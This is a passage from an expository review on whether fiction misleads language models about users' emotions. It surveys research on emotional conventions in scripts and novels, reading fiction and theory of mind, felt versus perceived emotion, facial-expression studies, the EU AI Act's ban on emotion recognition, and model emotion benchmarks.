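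Writers also tend to resolve a feeling before the scene or episode ends. One character confronts another, who confesses or apologizes, and the story can move on. In real life, annoyances often fade without anyone mentioning them. This is the least general of the five conventions. Bednarek notes that series that wrap up a story within each episode often have other stories that run longer. Many novels leave a quarrel unresolved for hundreds of pages.

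Even small words in a script can convey information about a character. Reichelt and Durham studied intensifiers in *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*, a series about a teenager who fights vampires, and found that "bloody", "terribly" and "extremely" helped mark characters as British. Some of the young women in the series also changed their use of "so" and "totally" as their circles of friends changed. Viewers can learn about a character from such choices because writers and actors made them with an audience in mind. A user who types "so annoying" usually doesn't intend the "so" to reveal anything.

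### Fiction that understates emotion

Much literary prose, unlike sitcoms, avoids naming feelings. Writing teachers tell students to "show, don't tell". The poet and critic T. S. Eliot argued that a writer should express an emotion through an "objective correlative", a set of objects, a situation or a chain of events that evokes it. For example, an untouched dinner might convey grief in a passage that never mentions it.

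Feldkamp, Overgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Sentiment Below the Surface*, tested whether this kind of writing has measurable features. They collected 6,300 lines of English and Danish literature from Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, Sylvia Plath's poetry collection *Ariel*, three fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen and a selection of Danish hymns. At least two people rated the feeling in each line from 0 (most negative) to 10 (most positive). A fairly small language model, which other researchers had trained to classify the sentiment of tweets, then scored the same lines.

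Feldkamp and colleagues set aside the lines that people had rated close to neutral, leaving 3,825 in which readers found a clear sentiment. The model scored 1,194 of these, or 31 percent, as neutral.

The researchers looked up the words in the missed lines in published lists of ratings to see what those lines had in common. The missed lines had more concrete words, which name things people can perceive directly, and fewer words linked with excitement, being in control, or sensations inside the body. This fits Eliot's idea, since the feeling seems to come from objects and events outside the character.

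The readers went through each text from beginning to end, while the model scored single sentences, which may explain some of its misses. A line about an old man carrying his mast home means more to someone who knows what happened to his fish. The researchers also deliberately left out GPT models, because they wanted to understand how sentiment-analysis tools differ from human raters, not to get the best score. The result therefore shows how literature can understate emotion, but not that a current assistant would miss it.

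Understatement also occurs outside literature. Feldkamp and colleagues repeated the test on other collections and found many of the same features in the blog posts and personal letters that the model misjudged. The model agreed with human ratings best on Facebook posts (a correlation of 0.78) and worst on travel guides (0.48), with fiction and poetry in between. A model trained on tweets seems to have trouble with several kinds of writing unlike tweets.

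On average, word choice in the literary texts was close to that of ordinary people. The table shows two of the ratings, one higher for more concrete words and the other higher for words more closely tied to sensations inside the body. In the third collection, people described to researchers times when they had felt an emotion.

| Collection | Concreteness (1 to 5) | Inner bodily sensation (0 to 5) |
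|---|---|---|
| The literary texts | 2.72 | 1.26 |
| Facebook posts | 2.70 | 1.43 |
| People's accounts of emotional events | 2.60 | 1.32 |

Individual lines and posts varied far more than these averages did. The averages also don't measure how a writer combines words, so they could leave out most of what makes Hemingway's style distinctive. Still, they don't support the idea that literature has its own vocabulary for describing feeling.

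The second premise therefore holds, but its consequences are hard to predict. Film and television characters announce their feelings more than people do. A model that expected the same of users might miss the distress of someone who writes only that it has been "a bit of a week". Readers of understated fiction have to infer what characters feel, and a model that had learned to do the same might wrongly infer distress from a message about a misaligned table. Fiction could push a model toward either mistake, depending on which books and scripts it had learned from.

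Novelists and scriptwriters intend the audience to work out what a character feels, and they provide the clues to do it. Real speakers often do not intend this. They may not want anyone to know how they feel, or may not have thought about it. None of these comparisons checked speakers' words against what they reported feeling, so they cannot show how often people in real conversations say "fine" to hide something.

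### One exchange written twice

The following scene is invented, in the manner of a popular novel:

> Ruth waited until the others had gone. "We had to cut all six of your slides," she said. "There wasn't time."
>
> Tom squared his papers against the edge of the desk, then squared them again. "That's fine."
>
> "You worked on them all weekend."
>
> "I said it's fine." He did not look up. Ruth stayed in the doorway, and after a while he put the papers down. "I wanted him to see that I could do it," he said.

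In a more plausible version, also invented, Ruth messages Tom on work chat at 4:12, "hey sorry, had to cut slides 9-14, no time". At 4:23 Tom replies, "ok fine". A minute later he asks whether she still needs the budget numbers, and she says Thursday will do. Neither mentions the slides again.

Tom may be just as hurt in the chat as he is in the scene. He may also be relieved to have less to present, and he may have spent the eleven minutes in a meeting.

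## Whether fiction teaches about real minds

A source can misrepresent how often something happens and still explain well how it happens. Poisonings are far more common in crime novels than in real life, but a reader may still learn from these novels why someone would poison a relative. Defenders of fiction can therefore accept that novels exaggerate how often people hide hurt, and argue that novels still teach what hurt is like and what it leads people to do.

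Psychologists have developed a theory of how fiction could teach people about real minds, and have tested whether reading it makes them better at understanding others. On average, reading fiction seems to help slightly, if at all. There is better evidence that it teaches the meanings of emotion words.

### Fiction as simulation

The psychologists Raymond Mar and Keith Oatley set out the theory in *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* (2008). They argue that a story is a simulation in two senses. It models the social world, much as a weather program models the atmosphere. Readers also experience the events in imagination, and feel something like a character's fear while knowing the danger is invented. In a magazine article, *The mind's flight simulator* (2008), Oatley called fiction "a kind of simulation that runs on minds."

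Simulations are most useful when several processes interact. It is easy to predict that people will want to be with someone they love and to retaliate against someone who harms them, but harder to predict what they will do when both are the same person. Mar and Oatley suggest that such a victim might even hurt herself, knowing that this would hurt the partner who loves her, and a novel has room to work through a case like that.

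Mar and Oatley accept that stories leave out most of life. A real walk to buy a newspaper involves birds, cars and strangers, but a story about it keeps only what matters to the characters' goals. The LessWrong essay *the bleeding mind* treats this selection as a source of error, while Mar and Oatley consider it a strength. They compare a story to the equation for a pendulum, which ignores the color of the weight. Because the equation is simple, engineers can apply it to other things that swing or bounce, such as a car's suspension.

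Physicists can check an equation for a pendulum against real pendulums, but novelists face no similar test of their characters, and an unlikely character may even attract readers. Novelists may also leave out causes that matter in life. If a man snaps at a colleague because he slept badly, a story that omits the bad night has to supply another reason.

Mar and Oatley also cite Aristotle, who wrote that history tells what has happened and poetry what could happen. Similarly, fiction may be a good guide to what a remark could mean but a poor guide to how often it means that. An assistant needs to know both. To use invented numbers, suppose novels correctly teach a model that hurt people are three times as likely as others to write "I'm fine, just fix the table." If one in twenty people in the late worker's position is hurt, her message raises the chance that she is hurt to about 14 percent.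 But if the model has also learned from novels that half of such people are hurt, it will put the chance at 75 percent. A model could therefore understand how hurt people talk and still misread most of the people who write to it.

Elkins applies a similar argument to language models. Research on biased decisions mostly describes people's choices from the outside, whereas a novel shows a decision as the character makes it, under social pressure and with incomplete information. Characters also talk about one thing while meaning another. In most kinds of writing, authors repeat or emphasize what is important, but in a mystery a casual remark at dinner may turn out to explain the murder. A model trained only on manuals and news might learn to ignore such remarks.

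That habit again raises the worry about treating every remark as a clue, but fiction also includes details that play no part in the plot. Elkins discusses one example, a barometer in Flaubert's story "A Simple Heart." The critic Roland Barthes argued that its purpose is to make the setting seem real.

Elkins presents all this as a hypothesis and accepts that other writing shares some of these features. Scientific papers record corrected errors, and diplomatic letters are full of indirect meaning. Fiction may simply contain more of these features in one place. Elkins also suspects that older novels are less useful for learning about people today. In *Robinson Crusoe*, emotional language often follows Christian belief in ways that many modern readers would find unfamiliar.

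### Experiments with readers

If the simulation theory is right, reading fiction should make people better at understanding others. The best-known test is a set of five experiments in *Reading literary fiction improves theory of mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013). Across the experiments, people who had just read literary fiction did better on tests of theory of mind than people who had read popular fiction, nonfiction or nothing. According to CultureCase (2014), a King's College London site that summarizes research, the second experiment had 114 participants, who read three excerpts from literary fiction, three from popular fiction, or nothing, and the fifth had 356 participants.

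The most common measure in this field is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people look at pictures of eyes and judge what each person is thinking or feeling. *The Impact of Fiction Reading on Social Outcomes* (Dodell-Feder, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the eyes belong to actors. The correct answers are therefore not reports of what anyone felt. Reading fiction could raise people's scores even if it taught them only the conventions for displaying emotion.

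Other researchers have mostly failed to reproduce the 2013 result. FORRT, a research organization that keeps a record of replications, lists six attempts in *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*. Four failed, one had mixed results and one succeeded.

According to the psychology blog OnFiction (2016), *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?* (Panero, Weisberg and colleagues, 2016) combined three separate studies and found no advantage for literary fiction on the eyes test. Kidd and Castano objected that the data included people who had not read the texts and that random assignment had failed. Panero's group replied in print that the original pattern did not appear even when Kidd and Castano reanalyzed the data in the way they thought best. Samur and colleagues (2018) found no effect in four more experiments.

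Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues made the successful attempt in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*. Their results largely agreed with the original ones, although they had also analyzed the 2013 paper's statistics and judged its evidence weak.

*Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition* (Dodell-Feder and Tamir, 2018) combined 53 results from 14 studies with about 3,500 participants. Overall, fiction readers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on social cognition than comparison groups (Hedges' g = 0.15). If this figure is right, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if reading fiction had no effect.

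This result was fragile, because leaving out any one of four particular studies made it narrowly miss statistical significance. The effect on the eyes test alone was 0.13, also not significant. Dodell-Feder and Tamir calculated that an experiment would need 1,102 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15. A single experiment with a few hundred people is therefore weak evidence about an effect this small, whether or not it finds one.

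Two later meta-analyses also found small benefits. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 experiments and includes outcomes such as knowledge and moral judgment. *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026) draws on only 12 studies, some of which looked at texts written to encourage kindness or moral behavior.

| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
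|---|---|---|---|
| Dodell-Feder and Tamir | Fiction with nonfiction or no reading | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction with any other activity | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.21 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction with nonfiction | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
| Wimmer and colleagues | Fiction with no reading | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.32 |
| Chang | Experiments on theory of mind and cognitive empathy | 0.27 | 0.10 to 0.44 |

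The comparison with nonfiction gave the smallest effect in the table, and it is the most relevant to training data because a developer who leaves out novels will usually train on other text instead. Publication bias may also have inflated the averages. In the experiments Wimmer and colleagues analyzed, the effect was 0.18 in published work and 0.04 in unpublished work, a difference just short of statistical significance.

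Most of these experiments used short texts, and a few pages may be too little to change anyone. Dodell-Feder and colleagues therefore asked some young adults to read fiction, and others to read nonfiction on subjects such as natural science, for 45 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. They told a third group not to read for pleasure. Among the 210 people they analyzed, the fiction readers did no better than either other group on theory of mind, empathy or social life. The nonfiction readers scored higher on empathy than the group told not to read for pleasure. The sample was modest, and the researchers could not stop participants from watching television or reading fiction for their courses.

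Studies in which people read whole books have had conflicting results. In an experiment by Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022), 104 people read an entire book over seven days, and those who read fiction improved no more than the others. But Pino and Mazza (2016), in *The Use of "Literary Fiction" to Promote Mentalizing Ability*, found some of the largest benefits in the field with groups of about 70 people.

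Researchers have also compared people who have read a lot of fiction over their lives with people who have read little. In the 2024 review, lifetime fiction reading had a correlation of 0.43 with verbal ability, but only 0.11 with empathy and 0.09 with theory of mind. Even the small correlations with empathy and theory of mind may arise partly because people who are interested in others choose to read novels.

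### Emotion words

Reading could still help people recognize emotions by teaching them the words for them. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Fiction Reading and Emotion Recognition*, Schwering, Ghaffari-Nikou and colleagues (2021) examined how different genres use emotion words. In fiction, "relief" usually names a feeling, as in "cry of relief," while other genres often use it in another sense, as in "hurricane relief fund." Fiction was an especially reliable source for complex emotions.

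They then tested 134 people and found that those with more experience of fiction were better at recognizing the emotions that fiction names in this way. In a second experiment, with 387 participants, experience of fiction predicted emotion recognition overall. The researchers did not assign anyone to read, so the results do not prove that fiction caused the difference. But the results do suggest that people could learn from fiction without imagining the experiences it describes, since a reader could learn what "relief" means by seeing it in many suitable sentences.

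A computer program can learn in the same way, as *Empath* showed in 2016. Researchers at Stanford University trained a small neural network on 1.8 billion words from Wattpad, a site where amateurs publish stories. The network learned which words occur in similar contexts. Given a few words for a category, it added others that were used in similar ways. The closest matches for "depressed" included "sad," "heartbroken" and "moody."

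The developers chose fiction because amateur writers tend to state feelings openly, as in "the broken vending machine perplexed her." They checked the categories against LIWC, a set of word lists that psychologists have tested extensively. They counted words from 12 categories, including sadness, anger, work and death, in tweets, reviews, online opinions and classic novels. Counts from the fiction-trained categories correlated with LIWC's at 0.90 on average. When they used a network trained on 100 billion words of Google News instead, the correlation fell to 0.84.

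News did significantly better than fiction in only one category, death, with a correlation of 0.91 against 0.86. The developers suggest that fiction associates death with fanciful events such as torture. News did much worse on work and religion, which is surprising because neither is a special subject of fiction. The developers had selected the starting words and other settings for the fiction version, which may have put news at a disadvantage.

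This is good evidence that fiction is a rich source of emotional vocabulary, even compared with a much larger collection of news. But the test measured only whether two sets of word lists gave similar counts, not whether the counts matched what the writers felt. Fiction is also less necessary for this purpose with modern models, which use the surrounding words to distinguish "relief" meaning a feeling from "relief" meaning aid.

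### Learning the wrong things

Readers can also learn false information from fiction. Wimmer and colleagues cite several experiments in which this happened even though people knew that fiction writers do not always stick to the facts. One proposed explanation is that readers remember a claim but forget its source, and then apply a rule from a fictional world to the real one.

Romance readers who came to expect their partners to behave like the characters would be a closer parallel to the worry about assistants. Stern and colleagues (2019) studied fiction reading and unhelpful beliefs about relationships, including the belief that partners should be able to read each other's minds. A person who believes this may expect a partner to see through "I'm fine," as Mia saw through Sean's "Fine" in the hospital. Wimmer and colleagues' meta-analysis averaged this study with studies of other kinds of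 thinking, so the result does not show whether romance readers are more likely to hold such beliefs.

*Empath* reports a different kind of distortion, found by using the tool to compare real hotel reviews with fake ones that other researchers had paid people to write. The fake reviews used significantly more words from 13 of the tool's 32 emotional categories, and the real reviews used more from none. Real guests wrote more about things like showers, parking and noise. The fake reviews were not novels, and their writers were trying to deceive, but the result shows that people may put more emotion into an experience they make up than into one they had.

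### From readers to models

The experiments with readers are hard to apply to language models because people already know so much about each other before they read a novel. Participants in the four-week study read for about 15 hours, after about two decades of living with other people, so they might have gained little even if the stories contained a lot of accurate information. A model begins pretraining without any such knowledge, so fiction could teach it far more. The results in people, both the weak ones and the small positive ones, are therefore poor evidence about whether fiction helps a model.

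Readers can also use experience to correct what novels get wrong. A person who has learned from romances that short answers hide hurt will meet many people who say "fine" and mean it, and can ask a friend when in doubt. In pretraining, a model can only compare novels with other text. That text may correct some mistakes, as when someone asks a forum whether a partner's "fine" was sincere and later reports that it was, but forum threads are also a selective record. Post-training adds human ratings of replies, but raters usually do not know how the user felt.

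How far the human results apply to models also depends on why fiction helps readers. Mar has suggested that a story may briefly make readers pay more attention to other people's thoughts. If that explains the benefit, the benefit is temporary, and readers have not learned anything lasting about people. The closest equivalent for a model would be a story in the current conversation, and novels in its training data would be irrelevant.

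Pretraining is much more like learning what emotion words mean from the sentences around them. That kind of learning also fits Roland and So's finding that novels improved BERT's predictions of the words "know" and "want" in encyclopedia articles.

The kind of fiction may matter too. Mar argues in *Evaluating whether stories can promote social cognition* that a story's effect probably depends at least as much on its content as on how the author tells it. Kidd and Castano reported an advantage for literary fiction over popular fiction. Dodell-Feder and Tamir used only the results for literary fiction from studies that tested both. The romances, fantasy novels and vampire books that made up so much of BookCorpus are closer to the popular fiction Kidd and Castano tested.

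## Felt emotion, perceived emotion and what counts as a misreading

Tests of how well computers read emotion often share a weakness of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which is that the correct answers are not reports of what anyone felt. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that the answers usually come from a text's readers rather than its author. Users write the text that models read, so a test can support the fourth premise, that models misread users, only if its answers reflect what the author felt.

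### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

Expressed emotion consists of the signs of feeling that a person gives, deliberately or not. It comes between the emotion the person feels and the one observers perceive.

The emotion a person feels, the emotion they show and the emotion others perceive can all differ. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a gift for finishing a task. Each child then opened a beautifully wrapped package in front of a smiling stranger and found a disappointing gift, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. The children made themselves smile and said thank you, but many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the present.

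Such a child feels disappointed but expresses a mixture of pleasure and disappointment. A stranger who notices only the smile will perceive pleasure. The stranger is right that the child is smiling but has misread the child.

Researchers do not always separate felt emotion from expressed or perceived emotion. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) complain that studies of faces confuse how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer the feeling behind them, and how others react to the outward appearance. Studies of text can have a similar problem. Li and colleagues asked social media users to choose the emotions expressed in their own posts, so the labels do not necessarily show what the users felt, even though the users chose them. Someone who wrote a cheerful post while feeling miserable could correctly have chosen "joy."

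### Choosing a standard

Calling a judgment a misreading requires some way of finding out what the person felt. The most common method is to ask, which is also the most relevant method for an assistant, since the user is the one who has the feeling. But some people find it very difficult to put feelings into words, and Barrett and colleagues note that a person can be in an emotional state without being aware of it. If a researcher asks the late worker on Friday how she felt on Tuesday night, she may also infer the answer from what she remembers typing, or choose one that makes her look good, especially if her employer will see it.

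Researchers can instead use the answer that most observers agree on. That is the right standard for judging how a message will sound to readers, but it is a weaker guide to felt emotion, since observers may agree only because they share a stereotype. Barrett and colleagues found that people match faces to emotions most consistently when choosing from a short list of words. When experimenters told stories about other states of mind, people readily called a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" instead of angry.

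Agreement also varies between cultures. Westerners associate a wide-eyed, gasping face with fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently read it as a threat to attack. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania, and suggests that people interpret faces using what their culture has taught them.

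The observers who judge a model's readings of emotion also watch films and read novels. If they and the model have both learned from fiction that a short reply means hurt, they will mark the model's mistake as correct. A test scored against observers could therefore miss the kind of error that the claim about fiction predicts.

Trained observers do not necessarily agree more than untrained ones with the person whose feelings they are judging. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) used conversations in which people had described a personal problem and received a reply. These support seekers had rated how the reply made them feel, such as how far they felt understood. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and communication experts then rated the same replies. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement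 with weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On six of the scales, the median agreement with the support seekers was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

These ratings concern the reply, not the problem that upset the person. Kumar and colleagues also warn that the crowdworkers' advantage may not be real. Support seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously to be polite, which would make their answers look alike.

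Measuring the body would avoid errors caused by politeness and poor memory, but no one has found a fixed bodily pattern for each emotion. Siegel and colleagues (2018) combined 202 studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. According to Barrett and colleagues, that analysis found no set of changes that reliably accompanies a particular emotion. An angry person may sweat more, less or the same amount as before, and people also sweat more in other emotional states. The search for a pattern is also circular, because researchers must first know which participants were angry, and they usually ask them or assume that an insult angered them.

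Self-report therefore remains the best standard for judging an assistant, if researchers collect it soon after the message and give people little reason to pretend. But one mismatch does not show that an assistant reads people badly. Suppose five in a hundred people who write "I'm fine, just fix the table" are hurt. An assistant that believes all hundred will be wrong about five, and it could hardly do better from the message alone. If fiction distorts a model's judgment, researchers should find errors mostly in one direction, such as inferring hurt far more often than people report it.

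### What faces reveal

Psychologists have examined the gap between felt and expressed emotion most thoroughly in faces. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that a scowl shows anger, a smile shows happiness, and other expressions show disgust, fear, sadness and surprise. Technology companies have sold software based on this view.

An observer who infers anger from a scowl needs to know how likely a scowling person is to be angry. That depends partly on reliability (how often angry people scowl) and specificity (how rarely people who are not angry scowl). The pattern must also hold across situations and cultures before anyone can apply it generally.

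Barrett and colleagues judged the evidence that facial expressions reveal emotion to be weak on reliability and mostly missing on specificity. They cite an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which people made the predicted face during an emotional event 22 percent of the time on average, with a range of 11 to 35 percent across individual emotions. By the criteria they adopted, 20 to 39 percent counts as weak support for the common view and 70 percent or more as strong support. Most studies had not reported how often people made the same face without feeling the emotion, which is needed to judge specificity.

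Context often explained people's facial expressions better than their feelings did. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in one and 25 of 119 in the other showed the smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

Video calls show a similar gap. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, researchers tried to make speakers feel anger, joy or sadness, and the speakers reported feeling the intended emotion. But the anger and sadness measured in their faces did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and speakers in the anger condition showed about as much facial joy as those in the joy condition.

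Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, updated the analysis. On average, emotions occurred with their predicted faces at a rate of 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when partial ones also counted. The intensity of a reported emotion correlated at 0.30 with the intensity of the predicted expression. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces, though defenders of the link between faces and emotions interpret the same numbers differently.

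Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* that these results show a substantial link, as much as one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also argued that the link would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not left some relevant studies, such as those measuring amusement, out of their main analysis of happiness.

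Large studies using machine learning have also found regularities. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) linked facial expressions to settings such as weddings and sporting competitions. The links were 70 percent preserved across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions are not random, but it concerns people's situations, not what they reported feeling. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* comes closer to felt emotion. It analyzed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

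Both sides can be right, because a link that is large by the standards of social psychology may still be too weak to judge one person by. A correlation of 0.30 means expression intensity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in emotion intensity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. Suppose they are angry 5 percent of the time, and also scowl 5 percent of the time when they are not angry. A scowl then raises the chance of anger from 5 to 21 percent, but an observer who infers anger from every scowl will still be wrong about four times out of five.

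The two sides also disagree about what causes the variation. Supporters of basic emotion theory hold that each emotion has a prototype, a typical expression that people modify when, for example, they hide a feeling out of politeness. Barrett and colleagues think the variation is too great for this explanation, and call the familiar facial expressions stereotypes, meaning simplified beliefs that people apply too widely.

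Many emotional conventions in fiction could be stereotypes in this sense. Barrett and colleagues mention *Inside Out* and *Lie to Me* among the works that present certain faces as universal signs of emotion. A novelist who writes "he scowled" relies on the same belief. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, however, examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. Given enough context, actors seem to vary their faces much as other people do.

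### From faces to typed words

A critique of face reading does not automatically apply to chat, because a user can state an emotion directly, as in "I'm furious about this." No facial movement is as specific, and an assistant that ignored such a self-report in favor of subtler clues would usually do worse.

But users who want a table fixed seldom include a statement like that, so any evidence of their mood has to come from indirect signs, such as the message's length, its punctuation or a swear word. Barrett's criteria apply to these signs as they do to scowls. Before treating a short reply as evidence of hurt, an assistant would need to know how often hurt people write short replies and how often everyone else does. Busy people often write them, so short replies probably have poor specificity as a sign of hurt.

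People also control their words better than their faces, so they can state a feeling much more clearly in text than they can show it on their faces, but they can also hide it more easily. The children with the broken sunglasses managed a smile but still slumped, while an adult typing "thanks, this is great!" can leave out every sign of disappointment.

Short messages are often ambiguous even when no one is hiding anything. In *Context Unlocks Emotions*, Yang, Kommineni and colleagues (2023) examined GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments that human readers have labeled with emotions. Readers labeled "Wow!!!" as excitement and surprise, but Yang and colleagues point out that it could equally express anger, annoyance or curiosity. "Noooo not the booze" could come from someone whose drink has just spilled or from someone turning down a beer, and a reader who sees only the comment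 can't tell which.

Li and colleagues measured how much this ambiguity matters. They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States, who labeled their own posts, and had up to six other people label each one. Some posts included images, but 44 percent were text only. Agreement between the users' own labels and the majority view of the human and machine annotators ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. People who shared the user's age group, gender and race did slightly better than others. Every kind of annotator had trouble with "neutral," which is probably the right label for a plain request to fix a table.

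The writers in that study had labeled the emotions they expressed in their posts, which observers should find easier to identify than the emotions they felt. The low agreement therefore suggests that the critique of face reading extends to much of what people write. It applies least when the writer names a feeling and has no reason to disguise it.

### Models trained on observers' labels

Most models that classify emotion learn from observers' labels because self-reports are scarce. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested how well such models predict what speakers themselves report, using scales for valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited).

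To measure success they used the concordance correlation coefficient. An ordinary correlation shows only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A model that always rated people as much happier than they were could still score a perfect 1. The concordance coefficient also takes off points for being too high, too low or too spread out:

concordance = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of the reports + variance of the predictions + squared difference between their means)

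Suppose four speakers rate their valence at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a model overestimates each rating by 0.2. The ordinary correlation is 1. The covariance and both variances are 0.05, and the squared difference between the means is 0.04, so the concordance is 0.10 ÷ 0.14, or about 0.71. A model whose predictions had no relation to the reports would score about 0.

El-Tawil and colleagues trained one model on audio and two on transcripts, using part of a collection of more than 150,000 podcast segments that observers had labeled. They tested the models on two other collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP. MuSE contains 273 monologues, and the speakers rated their own feelings right after each one. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations, and the actors rated their own feelings later, while watching the recordings. The table gives the score of the best podcast-trained model in each case.

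| Recordings | Scale | Concordance with observers | Concordance with speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSE (not acted) | Activation | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| MuSE (not acted) | Valence | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Activation | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| IEMOCAP (acted) | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In MuSE, the audio model predicted observers' ratings of speakers' activation (how excited they seemed) fairly well, with a concordance of 0.48. For speakers' ratings of their own activation, the concordance was only 0.03. The observers' ratings also showed no agreement with the speakers' own. A model trained on observers' ratings is unlikely to learn what the observers missed.

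The test's design may explain part of the drop, because observers rated short segments while speakers rated whole monologues. But averaging the models' predictions over each monologue made little difference.

The activation result also does not hold for IEMOCAP. El-Tawil and colleagues suggest that the timing of the self-reports explains much of the contrast. An actor who rates a feeling while watching the recording can see and hear the same signs as an observer, and may partly be judging the performance. This is a reason to prefer self-reports made in the moment, even though models score worse against them.

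The models did much better when speakers were talking about something that mattered to them. El-Tawil and colleagues had gpt-oss-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, based on questions such as whether the events were real or hypothetical. The model then predicted valence without extra training. At the highest level of significance, its concordance with speakers' reports was 0.8 in MuSE and 0.7 in IEMOCAP. At the two lowest levels, it was near zero in MuSE and about 0.25 in IEMOCAP.

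Using gpt-oss-20B both to sort the samples and to make the predictions is a weakness, because it may have given high significance to samples that were easy for it to interpret. The researchers checked only a tenth of its significance ratings for obvious errors. But two of the text models trained in other ways did about as well on the most significant MuSE samples, so the pattern does not depend on gpt-oss-20B's predictions alone.

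If the pattern holds for chat, an assistant is most likely to read someone's feelings correctly when they describe a divorce at length, and least likely with a message like the late worker's, which is six words long and mostly about a table. Even with MuSE monologues, which averaged 275 words, the models could barely predict how speakers felt when the subject mattered little to them.

### Emotion inference in EU law

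Since February 2025, the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble justifies the ban by citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified in research on faces.

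The article that contains the ban does not specify any kind of data, but the Act elsewhere defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data, such as facial images, are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics. The European Commission applied this definition to the ban in its 2025 guidelines. Under those guidelines, the ban covers a system that infers emotion from facial expressions or typing rhythm, but not one that infers it from the content of written text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read the article more broadly.

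This rule would therefore allow an employer's assistant to infer from the late worker's wording that she was upset. If she spoke the same words aloud and the system inferred her mood from her tone of voice, the ban would probably apply. This distinction does not depend on which inference is more accurate.

Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk, and anyone who uses it must inform the people exposed to it. These rules use the same definition, so they do not cover inferences from the content of typed messages either.

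## What theory-of-mind and emotional-intelligence tests measure

Most tests of how well models understand people use invented characters. The model reads a few sentences about a character and has to say what the character believes, feels or should do. There is no real person to ask, so the correct answer comes from the test's author, a psychological theory or a panel of readers.

Recent models do very well on most of the older tests, which shows that they can follow the feelings in a clearly told story. These results are weaker evidence about the fourth premise, that models misread users, because no author chose a user's feelings.

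### Five kinds of test

The best-known kind of theory-of-mind test measures understanding of false beliefs. In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The test-taker must say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that Anne moved it.

In a faux pas test, test-takers judge whether a character has said something hurtful without realizing it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Jill, who has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round. Lisa calls the curtains horrible and hopes Jill will get some new ones. To pass, test-takers have to identify the remark and answer that Lisa did not know the curtains were new.

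In other tests, the test-taker reads a short vignette and identifies the emotion it implies. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) quotes an item in which an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace. The options for what Alfonso feels are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness, and the expected answer is relief.

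Appraisal tests also describe how the character evaluates the event. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Amy, who wants to attend a local state college but is rejected there and accepted by a private college. If Amy thinks admission is mostly luck, the theory behind the test predicts disappointment. If she thinks she could have influenced the decision, it predicts frustration. A question can also give Amy's emotion and ask which college she wanted.

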